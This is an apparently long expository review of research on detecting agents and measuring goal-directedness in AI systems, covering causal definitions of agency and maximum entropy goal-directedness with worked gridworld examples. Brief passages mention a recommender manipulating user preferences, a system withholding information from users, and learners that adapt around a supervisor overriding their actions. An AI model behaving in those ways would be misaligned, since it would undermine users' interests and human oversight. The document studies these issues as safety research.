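One of the machine-learning examples is an actor-critic system, in which a critic learns to estimate rewards and an actor uses the estimates to choose actions. The critic produces a list Q with an estimated reward for each action. The actor's action A influences the state S, which determines the reward R. Kenton and colleagues assume that the actor's only objective is to maximize the critic's estimate for the chosen action, so its utility is Y = Q(A). The critic's objective is to make this estimate accurate, so its utility is W = −(R − Y)².

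Suppose there are two levers and the critic's list is (0.2, 0.9). The actor pulls the second lever, so Y is 0.9. If the reward is 1, W is −0.01. An experimenter then rewires the levers so that the second one leads to a state with no reward. If the critic's rule is held fixed, the actor keeps pulling the second lever because its utility depends only on the critic's list, so there is no arrow from S̃ to Ã. The critic would change its estimate, so there is an arrow from S̃ to Q̃. That arrow isn't terminal, since it disappears if the state no longer affects the reward. The terminal arrows go from Ỹ to Ã and from W̃ to Q̃, and nothing connects them, so the algorithm finds two agents.

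This corrects the easy mistake of treating the critic as the only agent. Paul Christiano had pointed out to the researchers that one could reasonably draw the system that way. The standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although the actor and critic together plainly are. Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser diagram, with fewer variables and a single agent, as an accurate description of the same system, so the number of agents depends on the choice of variables as well as on the program.

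As with the mouse, they reasoned about what an optimal actor and critic would do. They didn't train either one.

### Three ways for a trained policy to adapt

A frozen policy no longer changes, so it seems to fail the definition, and Kenton and colleagues accept this. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone converts the heater into a cooler, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but say that the learnt policy in general isn't one. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

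An experimenter who wants to include that process can retrain the policy after each intervention. D̃ is then the retrained policy. For example, the mouse in the corridor of five squares learned to move right because the cheese was always in square 5. If the cheese is in square 1 during retraining, the new policy will move left, and the algorithm will label the cheese reward as the utility. That label correctly describes the training process, but the original policy still goes to the wrong end when someone moves the cheese after training. A test based on retraining can't detect this failure because it identifies the goal that training rewarded, not the one the policy learned.

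The result of retraining also depends on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies learners whose chosen actions a supervisor may replace before they take effect. Suppose the three-square world has no ice, the cheese is on the right, and a supervisor reverses every choice the mouse makes. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest total reward will learn to choose left, and the mouse will get the cheese. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. If it learns from the actions the supervisor carried out, it learns that going right leads to the cheese, so the mouse keeps choosing right and ending up on the left. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfying the equations behind Q-learning is optimal for a world without the supervisor, whatever the supervisor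 does.

Kenton and colleagues use the same setting as an example. They draw an arrow from the supervisor's mechanism to the agent's decision rule, because ignoring the supervisor would generally be suboptimal. Retraining by Q-learning wouldn't produce that arrow, and the algorithm, read literally, might not identify an agent at all. If the supervisor ignores the mouse's choices and moves it at random, those choices have no effect, but Q-learning still learns where the cheese is, and the learned policy still changes when the cheese moves. This fails the second check for a terminal arrow, so the algorithm would label the mouse's choice a chance variable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Q-learning breaks its assumptions about optimal play and unmotivated switches, but it shows that an ordinary training method can easily break them.

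How much of the system the engineers retrain also matters. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a recommender system chooses content to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If the engineers fit the predictions to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way, whereas earlier work had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. If the engineers derive the predictions another way, the policy may not depend on how people react.

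The experimenter can let the policy observe the change instead of retraining it. One would test a person the same way, by telling them that the ice has become more slippery. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2023), an essay on the same approach, describes adaptation at several speeds. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. The essay places language models near the fast end because a user can teach them some things in a prompt.

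This kind of test is more informative about a particular policy. The maze networks of Langosco and colleagues still went to the corner when the cheese was moved, though it was in view, so reaching the cheese was evidently not their goal, even though training had rewarded it. But the test fits the formalism less well. A frozen policy that goes to the cheese wherever it is follows the same rule before and after the cheese moves. Only its input and action differ, so D changes but D̃ doesn't. Counting this as adaptation requires treating the cheese's position as part of the background instead of as something the policy observes.

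*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) assumes a "policy oracle", a function that returns a policy for each intervention on the environment. One of its algorithms mixes two interventions in varying proportions to find the point at which the best decision changes, as a step towards working out how the environment's variables affect each other. Because the oracle is a mathematical assumption, anyone applying the algorithm to a trained network would have to decide whether to change the network's weights or only its input for each new intervention.

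Finally, the experimenter can keep the weights fixed and change the environment in a way the policy can't observe. D̃ can't change in response, so no arrow points into it and the algorithm finds no agent. The result is the same for an expert policy, a random policy and the rock in the pipe. Changing the environment after training, as researchers have done with Atari games, can still show how a policy behaves after the change, but under this definition it can't distinguish one frozen policy from another.

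### The dispute over mechanism labels

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that its definition of an agent depends on which variables are labelled as mechanisms, a choice the theory leaves arbitrary. In their example, cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a mouse sees where it is before moving. The location of the cheese influences the move, and both determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent when some variables in this causal structure are labelled as mechanisms, as they are in Kenton and colleagues' approach, but finds none when all are treated as ordinary variables.

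Ryan Carey had raised a similar problem in the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which introduced the paper. He thought the definition worked well once someone had divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but saw no procedure for dividing up a physical system this way. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether anything in an ant that goes into battle represents a desire for its queen to survive. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and concluded that the paper mainly made clear how hard it is to identify agents.

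Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, replied that repeated interaction provides a natural division between mechanisms, which persist from round to round, and object-level variables, which describe what happens within a round. He pointed to an appendix about a program that repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms. The program's rule in the second round depends on which arm it chose in the first round and what that arm paid, and the payout depends on the machine's settings. If the model omits the first round's events, it has a direct arrow from the settings to the rule.

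This makes the labels less arbitrary, since they follow from how often things change. Strangely, though, a mouse that slowly learns where the cheese is over a thousand trials, with the cheese always in the same place, has adapted its policy. If the cheese moves on every trial and the mouse looks for it and runs straight there, its policy never changes, although most people would consider this mouse more capable. A commenter on another copy of the *Discovering Agents* post raises a related objection, that an agent capable of reflection can change its policy after a single event, so one can't safely assume that policies stay fixed within a round.

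Everitt answered that the reflex and the ant would both be different if evolution had taken place in a different world. They inherit their agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted them with "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A researcher would need this distinction for trained policies, but he described his ideas about it as half-developed.

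The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which someone then builds and which gives correct or incorrect readings. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes it the utility. They accept this and say that labels make sense only relative to a choice of variables.

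This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to identify a policy's goal. If the experimenter omits U from the three-square world, X no longer influences anything in the model. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ becomes terminal, and the algorithm identifies position as something the mouse values for its own sake. It would then fail to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to be on the right, even though interventions should reveal the difference. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to treat utilities as hypotheses that the researcher adds to the model instead of looking for them among its existing variables.

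### Degrees of adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues also criticize the algorithm for giving a yes-or-no answer, while the philosophical view behind it allows degrees. The algorithm draws an arrow whenever two distributions differ, however slightly. Suppose the cheese moves mostly to the left, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and two mice that always chose right respond differently. One now always chooses left and gets the cheese 70% of the time. The other still chooses right 99% of the time and gets the cheese 30.4% of the time. With enough data, the algorithm draws the same arrow for both.

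*Agency from a causal perspective* had already suggested how to measure degrees of adaptation. One could record how quickly a system adapts, and compare its performance with and without an intervention. One common measure is regret, the gap between a system's performance and the best it could have achieved. After the cheese moves, the first mouse has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 0.396. The range of environmental changes a system handles well would measure its robustness, and the range of new utilities it can take on would measure how easily someone could redirect it. The essay proposes these measures for future research and computes none of them.

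### From thought experiments to trained policies

MacDermott and colleagues also call the algorithm theoretical, whereas they consider their own measure straightforward to implement. No one seems to have published results from running the algorithm on data from trained policies. The examples in *Discovering Agents* are all worked out by reasoning. The closest data may come from Langlois and Everitt's experiments with several learning algorithms under modified actions, whose results agreed with their theory. But those experiments came earlier and were not a search for agents.

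The amount of computation required is one obstacle. zac_kenton estimated in the comments that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he hadn't considered the question in detail. The number of pairs to test grows at that rate, but in the simplest version of the procedure, ruling out a single arrow means trying every setting of all the other variables. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, such settings. If every new setting of the environment requires retraining, each test also needs at least one training run, and probably several, because random variation between runs could otherwise look like adaptation. The paper mentions that more efficient methods exist under further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number. He expected this to usually preserve the presence or absence of an agent, but not the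 number of agents or which variables are decisions, and he had no results to confirm this.

Everitt wasn't much troubled by this. He wrote that the work's main value was to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". When another commenter pointed out how often the paper refers to experiments and empirical data, he said he had put it too strongly. He cares that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this gives the concept of an agent a definite meaning. That is a reasonable aim for a definition, but it doesn't give researchers a way to score a trained network.

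MacDermott and colleagues concede that interventions test a policy outside the conditions in which it normally runs, while their own measure doesn't necessarily do so. Their measure can give very different scores to two almost identical policies if the policies act differently in the starting state and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. In the corridor mouse example, moving the cheese once is enough to distinguish between two goals that both fit the mouse's behaviour in training.

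## Maximum entropy goal-directedness and how it is computed

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a hypothesis about an agent's goal predicts its behavior than random guessing does. MacDermott and colleagues introduce it with the example of a mouse that stands between two squares, sees which one holds the cheese, and moves left or right. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. They hypothesize that it wants the cheese, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. They then work out how a mouse with this goal and this success rate would probably behave, and compare these predictions with random guessing.

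### The most random policy for each level of success

The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese predicts, on its own, that the mouse will always take it, which is wrong one time in five. MacDermott and colleagues don't want to assume that only perfect systems have goals, so they make a separate prediction for each average utility that a policy could attain, in this case from −1 to +1. Different policies can have the same average utility. A mouse that takes the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on, has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and so does a mouse that always takes it on the right but only 60% of the time on the left. For each average utility, MacDermott and colleagues predict the most random policy that attains it.

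Entropy measures the randomness of a choice. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). This is 0.69 (ln 2) for a fair coin, 0.50 for an 80–20 choice and 0 for a certain outcome. The first mouse has an entropy of 0.50 on both sides. The second has 0 on the right and 0.67 on the left, an average of 0.34. The first mouse is therefore more random, and no mouse with an average utility of 0.6 has a higher average entropy.

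This choice follows the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Any less random prediction would assume something about the mouse beyond its level of success, such as that it does better on the right. If an observer knows only certain averages of a system's behaviour, the most random policy with those averages also has the smallest worst-case prediction loss. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended this guarantee to sequences of decisions. Predicting 80% on both sides gives an average loss of 0.50 per move for every mouse with an average utility of 0.6, including the lopsided one. An observer who assumed the mouse was lopsided would have a lower loss if that was correct, but an infinite loss if the mouse missed even once on the right.

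For a sequence of decisions, Ziebart and colleagues use causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far. This differs from the entropy of the whole trajectory when the environment is also random. Suppose a mouse chooses between a dry door that leads to one square and an icy door that sends it sliding to one of four squares at random, and an observer knows nothing about its goal. Maximising causal entropy gives each door a probability of 50%, whereas maximising trajectory entropy would give the icy door 80%, because the random slide adds to the total. Gleave and Toyer warn of this bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

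### The score

In an MDP, MacDermott and colleagues prove, there is exactly one most random policy for each attainable utility, and it is a soft-optimal policy, one that favours better actions exponentially. For a single decision d in situation s, it has the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(s, d)) / Σ_d′ exp(β × U(s, d′))

where U(s, d) is the expected utility of the action. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy prefers better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes optimal. Negative values describe policies that do worse than random.

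Changing the level of success is the same as changing β, so for an MDP the definition of MEG becomes

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(d_t | s_t) − ln(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over all decisions, k is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over runs of the policy π. The first logarithm is the log probability of the action π took under the goal hypothesis, and the second is its log probability under random choice.

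A soft-optimal mouse takes the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing uniformly, so MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always takes the cheese, the best β is infinite and the average log probability is 0, so MEG is 0.69. The paper labels the soft-optimal policy with a utility of 0.8, but that is the probability of getting the cheese. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the expected utility is 0.6.

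MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. An observer who starts with even odds would typically need about 24 moves from the 80% mouse to reach odds of 100 to 1, but only 7 from the mouse that never misses. MEG stays at 0.19 per move for the first mouse and 0.69 for the second regardless of the recording's length, unlike the posterior probability of Orseau and colleagues.

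The score assumes that goal-seekers err as a soft-optimal policy does, often making mistakes that lose little utility and rarely making ones that lose a lot. This is more realistic than the behaviour of the agents in the balloon maze, which were equally likely to err at every step. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes assumptions of this kind as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

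### Why an existing method wasn't enough

Ziebart and colleagues used maximum causal entropy for inverse reinforcement learning. Their method takes a list of features, such as how often a mouse gets cheese and how often it hits a wall, and finds the most random policy whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. That policy gives exponentially more probability to actions with a higher weighted sum of the features, and one can read the weights as a reward function.

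The maximum causal entropy method works well with imperfect demonstrations. In one experiment, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the actions of an optimal controller for a simulated hovering helicopter to produce five imperfect flights of 100 steps each. An earlier method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, produced a poor controller because no such function existed for these flights. The controller from the maximum causal entropy method performed better than the demonstrations.

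However, the method only finds reward functions that are weighted sums of the chosen features, and it can't test a proposed utility function. Researchers often replace the weighted sum with an arbitrary function anyway. Gleave and Toyer note that the original justification no longer applies when the reward isn't linear, although the approach seems to work well in practice.

This shortcut has a serious flaw for measurement. It amounts to fixing β at 1, which makes the result depend on the scale of the utilities. With utilities of +1 and −1, the model takes the cheese with probability 0.88, and the average log probability for a mouse that always takes the cheese is −0.13. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 raises the model's probability to 0.98 and the average log probability to −0.018. The mouse would therefore appear more goal-directed towards the doubled utility function, although both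 functions describe the same preferences.

MacDermott and colleagues present these two figures as if they applied to the mouse from their main example, but they are correct only for a mouse that never misses. For the 80% mouse, the figures are −0.53 and −0.82, so doubling the utility makes the fit worse, even worse than guessing. The predictions become overconfident, and each miss worsens the fit sharply. Choosing the best β removes the problem, because doubling the utility halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

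### What the definition guarantees

The same reasoning works for any change of scale. Replacing U with a × U + b, where a isn't zero, relabels each level of utility but doesn't change the most random policy at that level, so MEG stays the same. This is a reasonable requirement, because utility functions usually have no natural zero or unit.

Since a can be negative, U and −U also give the same score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 with respect to cheese, as high as a mouse that always takes it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and never getting the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always getting it. For anyone who disagrees, they offer a signed variant that multiplies the score by −1 if the policy's expected utility is below that of random choice, so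 the mouse that runs away would score −0.69. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) later used a signed scale, where 1 means full goal-directedness, 0 means random performance and negative values mean worse than random.

The sign of the score matters when a researcher tests one stated goal, because a high unsigned score for "keeps the user informed" could come from a system that consistently withholds information from the user. The sign doesn't matter when the researcher searches over a class of utility functions that contains −U whenever it contains U, because avoiding cheese is then a separate goal in the class.

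MEG can't be negative, because β = 0 is always an option and gives the same predictions as random choice. It also can't exceed the number of decisions times ln k, because no log probability is greater than 0. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The maximum is 5.5 for eight choices between two actions and 138.6 for a hundred choices among four. A score of 5 is therefore close to the maximum in the first problem and far below it in the second, so comparing scores across problems requires at least dividing by the maximum.

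### Goals out of reach

If a policy can't affect the value of a utility function, its MEG with respect to that function is zero. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that attains it is uniform random choice. This is also the baseline MEG compares against, so there is no improvement in prediction.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) see a problem with this case in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If the mouse's world has no cheese, every policy is optimal for getting cheese, and they object that wandering about becomes indistinguishable from looking for it. They acknowledge in a footnote that MEG is 0 here, but argue that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese, since 0 is also the highest possible score.

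That seems a strained way to read a score of 0, but the objection points to an ambiguity. A stone that can't move scores 0, and so does a mouse that could easily get the cheese but ignores it. The score doesn't distinguish a lack of ability or opportunity from a lack of interest.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the utility rewards ending up in the black hole, MEG is 0, because the proof only requires every policy to have the same expected utility. This holds even if the causal graph has an arrow from the mouse's moves to the outcome. They suggest that the result depends on how one formalises the situation, because the moves affect the mouse's path. A utility that rewards falling in from the left would give a different result, but it represents a different goal.

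### Means that look like ends

MEG also applies to goals that serve other goals. Suppose a dispenser drops a piece of cheese with probability 0.9 if a mouse is in square 5, with probability 0.2 if it is in square 4, and never otherwise. A utility of 1 for cheese then gives every policy the same expected utility as a utility of 0.9 for being in square 5 and 0.2 for being in square 4. The two utility functions lead to the same predictions, so the mouse's MEG with respect to position is at least as high as its MEG with respect to cheese.

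MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any variables through which all of the policy's influence on the target passes. They call such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal, because the system behaves as if it valued them for their own sake. Researchers don't need to look arbitrarily far ahead, since a system that is goal-directed towards something next week must also be goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. But they can't tell from MEG alone whether a goal is a means or an end.

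The reverse doesn't hold. A mouse that always goes to square 1 has high MEG with respect to position, although it never gets cheese from the dispenser.

### Computing the score for a stated utility

MacDermott and colleagues give two algorithms for MDPs, one for a known utility function and one that searches for a utility function. The first has to find the best β. It repeats three steps until β stops changing:

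1. Compute the soft-optimal policy for the current β.
2. Compare the average utility of π, the policy being scored, with that of the soft-optimal policy.
3. Increase β if π does better and decrease it if π does worse.

The mouse in the corridor of five squares starts in square 3 and makes two moves. Its utility is 1 if it ends in square 5, where the cheese is, and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four possible sequences, moving right twice, leads to the cheese. Suppose the policy we are scoring gets there half the time.

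Soft value iteration, the procedure for the first step, is dynamic programming with a smoothed maximum, in which worse actions count as well. It works backwards from the last decision:

Q_t(s, d) = E [ U_t + (1/β) × ln Σ_d′ exp(β × Q_(t+1)(s′, d′)) ]

Q_t(s, d) is the soft value of taking action d in state s at step t, U_t is the utility at that step, and s′ is the next state. The soft-optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q_t).

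In the corridor, we can compute this by adding up weights. With β = ln 3, a sequence ending at the cheese has a weight of e^β = 3 and any other has a weight of 1. One of the two sequences from square 4 ends at the cheese, so their weights add up to 4. Neither of the two from square 2 does, so theirs add up to 2. The soft-optimal mouse therefore moves right first with probability 4/6. From square 4, it moves right again with probability 3/4, so it gets the cheese half the time.

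Weighting whole trajectories in this way works only because the corridor has no randomness. If the floor were icy, a trajectory in which the mouse happened to slide to the cheese would get a high weight even though the mouse can't control where it slides, and the model would wrongly predict that the mouse gambles on such slides. The formula avoids this by averaging over chance events before comparing actions.

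The second step gives the size of the change in β, because the slope of the average log probability with respect to β equals the difference between the two average utilities. At β = 0, the model moves at random and gets the cheese 25% of the time, while the mouse gets it 50% of the time, so the slope is 0.25. With a step size of 1, β rises to 0.25. The model now gets the cheese 30% of the time, so the slope is 0.20 and β rises to 0.45. β settles at ln 3, or about 1.10, where the two success rates match. The resulting MEG is 0.14 out of a maximum of 1.39.

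This search finds the true value because the average log probability is a concave function of β. It has a single peak, so an algorithm that keeps going uphill can't get stuck on a lower one. If the mouse always gets the cheese, the average keeps rising as β grows and the algorithm never reaches a maximum, but the score still converges and is already 1.37 at β = 5.

### Success rates and errors

The average log probability that a soft-optimal policy assigns to another policy's actions is β times that other policy's expected utility, minus a term that depends only on β and the environment. This follows from a derivation in Gleave and Toyer's primer, though MacDermott and colleagues don't spell it out. A policy therefore affects its MEG only through its expected utility. For example, suppose a second corridor mouse always moves right first and then flips a coin. It gets the cheese half the time,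 like the first mouse, so it also has a MEG of 0.14, even though all its mistakes come on the second move.

Within a single environment, known-utility MEG therefore ranks all policies that do better than random in the same order as their average utility. Its scale also reflects how hard a given utility is to attain by chance. In the corridor, a mouse that always reaches square 5 scores 1.39, because only one of the four sequences leads there. A mouse that never reaches it scores 0.29, because three of the four sequences miss it. The best and worst policies score equally only when minimizing utility leaves as little freedom in choosing actions as maximizing it.

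For trained policies, this is both a strength and a weakness. A policy that goes straight to its goal from most squares but gets stuck in one corner isn't reclassified as a device, which could happen under Orseau and colleagues' comparison. But it has the same known-utility MEG as a policy that makes scattered mistakes and has the same average utility, so the score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of mistakes.

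### Searching for a utility function

Often a researcher has no particular goal in mind to test for. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. For such cases, they define unknown-utility MEG as the highest MEG over a class of utility functions.

The second algorithm represents the class with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a utility. It adjusts β as before, and in each round it also takes a gradient step on the network's parameters. To compute that step, it compares how changing the parameters would affect the utility of the states π visits and the utility of the states the model visits.

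Suppose the utility function is a table with one number for each square of the corridor, instead of a network, and the mouse moves right twice, visiting squares 4 and 5 once each. A random model visits square 4 half the time and square 5 a quarter of the time. The first update therefore raises the utility of square 4 by 0.5 times the step size and that of square 5 by 0.75 times the step size, and it lowers the utilities of the other three squares. The next soft-optimal policy then goes right more often, and the process repeats until the model's visits match the mouse's as closely as they can.

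(Anyone implementing this from the paper should know that the printed update for the network parameters starts from β where it should start from the parameters themselves. The exact slope also has an extra factor of β, which leaves the direction unchanged as long as β is positive.)

With a neural network, the average log probability generally isn't concave in the parameters, so the algorithm can stop at a local maximum. The score it returns is still the MEG for the utility function it found, which makes it a lower bound on the maximum over all utility functions the network can represent. It is also a lower bound for the class of all possible utility functions on the same variables, because the network may be unable to represent the best of them. If the researcher estimates the soft values or average utilities from samples, the lower bound is only approximate.

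A high score therefore shows that some utility function predicts the policy well, but a low score may only mean that the search failed. Using the table avoids this problem in a small gridworld, because the utility is then linear in its parameters and the convexity result of Ziebart and colleagues implies that gradient methods find the global maximum. A network is necessary when there are too many states to list.

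Neither algorithm works from recordings alone. Recordings of π can be used to estimate the average over its behaviour, but computing soft-optimal policies requires either running other policies in the environment or knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the framework also treats the rest of the world as a fixed background, which fails when there are several agents. They describe two mice that smell the same cheese and decide at the same time where to go. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and they argue that this mutual reasoning quickly becomes intractable to model. The objection is weaker for frozen policies, because a second mouse whose policy doesn't change is part of the environment. Ziebart and colleagues use this reduction for games in which agents take turns. When they had to infer all the agents' policies together,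 they settled for a procedure that may not find the best solution. Scoring a policy whose opponents adapt to it would be similarly hard.

### What the goal may be about

To exclude the trivial fits, MacDermott and colleagues define utility over target variables that don't include the actions. A researcher might choose the states of an MDP, or only whether the mouse gets the cheese. In the second case, there are effectively three utility functions: cheese is better than no cheese, worse, or equally good. All others differ from these only in scale.

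The choice of target variables can change the score completely. The table shows the scores of four mice under three choices of target. Each mouse sees the cheese on the left or right and makes one move.

| Mouse | Getting the cheese | Square reached | Square reached and cheese location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
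| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always takes the cheese ends up on each side equally often, so no utility function over the square reached predicts its moves better than guessing. A researcher who considered only position would conclude that the mouse had no goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness, so finding no evidence doesn't necessarily mean the policy isn't goal-directed.

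If variables are added until none are missing, the trivial fits return, as they did with pairs of successive squares in the corridor. In the last column, every deterministic mouse scores 0.69 whatever it does, so the score measures only how deterministic the policy is.

Sometimes a researcher has to include such variables anyway. A robot that fetches a red or a blue block on request appears to have no goal if the only target variable is the colour of the block it brings back. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that the target variables must include the instruction when a system takes instructions. But then a robot that always brings the wrong block, or always the red one, also gets the maximum score. The researcher has to decide which of these patterns counts as a goal before choosing the variables.

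Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related question about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or only to have it. If two such descriptions predict the same moves, MEG gives them the same score. Telling them apart requires an environment where they lead to different moves, such as one with two kinds of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this, since they call MEG "highly dependent" on the chosen variables.

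## Maximum entropy goal-directedness on CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a gridworld with 4 rows and 10 columns. They first scored policies that moved more and more randomly, and then optimal policies for easier and harder goals. The scores mostly changed in the expected direction. But the policies were almost certainly computed exactly rather than trained, and one column of the results may contain a misplaced decimal point.

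### The grid and the policies

A walker starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. The squares between them in the top row are a cliff. The reward is +10 for each step in the goal square, −10 for each step on a cliff square and −1 for each step anywhere else. On each move, wind carries the walker one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. The direct route crosses the whole cliff, so a good policy is to move down first and then right, keeping some distance from the cliff because of the wind.

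For known-utility MEG, MacDermott and colleagues used the environment's reward function. For unknown-utility MEG, they searched over the utility functions that a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units can represent. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, so a personal laptop was enough to run everything.

The paper describes the policies as optimal or ε-greedy for a stated reward and mentions no training. The software also suggests that the policies were computed directly. MacDermott and colleagues adapted an algorithm from imitation, an open-source library for learning from demonstrations. The algorithm's code reads the transition probabilities from a table and works backwards from the last step to find the policy. A comment on the class that stores the result says that it "Cannot be trained". The library's tutorial for the algorithm, *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional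 Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, computes its expert policy this way and also uses CliffWorld, in a version 7 columns wide. If MacDermott and colleagues did the same, they trained only the utility network, which is part of the method for measuring goal-directedness.

The library's function returns a soft-optimal policy with β = 1, although the tutorial calls it optimal. The difference is tiny when rewards are this large. A move worth 11 points less than the best one is about 60,000 times less likely.

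The tutorial also shows that every CliffWorld run lasts exactly 40 steps and that the walker collects +10 for each step it spends in the goal square. The best run earned 334 points, from 34 steps at +10 and 6 at −1. MacDermott and colleagues don't state the length of their runs, but their highest score, 37.8, requires at least 28 steps if there are four possible moves, because each step can add at most ln 4, or about 1.39.

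### Larger goals

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from the corner along the top row and down the last column. They computed an optimal policy for each goal length and scored its goal-directedness. The unknown-utility scores are means over several runs of the search, because the network starts from random weights.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
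|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They interpret the middle column to mean that an easier goal provides weaker evidence, because the more policies do well on a reward function, the less reason there is to think that any one of them was optimising it.

When a policy is optimal, the best β is infinite, and the model becomes the most random optimal policy. Known-utility MEG then equals the maximum possible score minus that model's entropy, so it measures how much the goal restricts the choice of actions. If the runs had 40 steps, as in the tutorial, the maximum would be 55.5 nats, and a score of 37.8 would mean that the most random optimal policy has 17.7 nats of entropy.

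Most of that freedom probably comes after the walker has arrived. In the top right corner, moving up or right pushes it against a wall, so it stays in the goal square. A free choice between two moves is worth 0.69 nats, and about 25 such steps would account for all 17.7. Once the goal region has a length of 2 or more, moving left or down from the corner also leads to a goal square, so the walker can make any move from there without losing reward. The first extension therefore made the goal far easier to stay in, though not much easier to reach, which would explain why it lowered the score so much more than the second.

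The unknown-utility scores hardly fell. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to optimal policies heading for the nearest goal squares, which means they do just as well on a narrower utility function that rewards only those squares. Fewer policies do well on the narrower function, so doing well on it is stronger evidence of goal-directedness. To support this explanation, they show how often the optimal policies for goal regions of lengths 1 and 4 visit each square. With the longer region, the policy still consistently aims for the same part of it.

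This is plausible, but it partly depends on which optimal policy the software produced. A policy that went to the nearest goal square and then moved at random within the region would earn the same reward. It would also have the same known-utility MEG, which depends only on the average reward. Its unknown-utility MEG would presumably be lower, since its later moves would be harder to predict from any utility function. The narrower goal may therefore come from how the software chose among equally good moves.

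MacDermott and colleagues could have tested their explanation by writing down the narrower utility function and computing its known-utility score. They don't report doing so, or what utility functions the search found. The imitation tutorial gives a reason for caution about that explanation. A network of the same size, fitted to the expert's behaviour, produced a policy that earned about 325 points on average, the same as the expert. But the tutorial describes the learned reward function as quite different from the true one. It gave squares just below the top row almost as much reward as the squares above them, because the wind would soon blow the walker there anyway. A search on the larger grid could likewise have found a function that predicts the moves well without singling out the nearest goal squares.

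(The hidden layer is necessary for this kind of fit. The tutorial describes each square by its coordinates, and when the reward had to be a linear function of these, the resulting policy earned only 116 points.)

### Two irregularities

The known-utility score rises again, from 16.8 to 18.9, when the goal region grows from 3 to 4. MacDermott and colleagues don't comment on this rise. It can't be noise from random starting weights, because the known-utility calculation doesn't use any.

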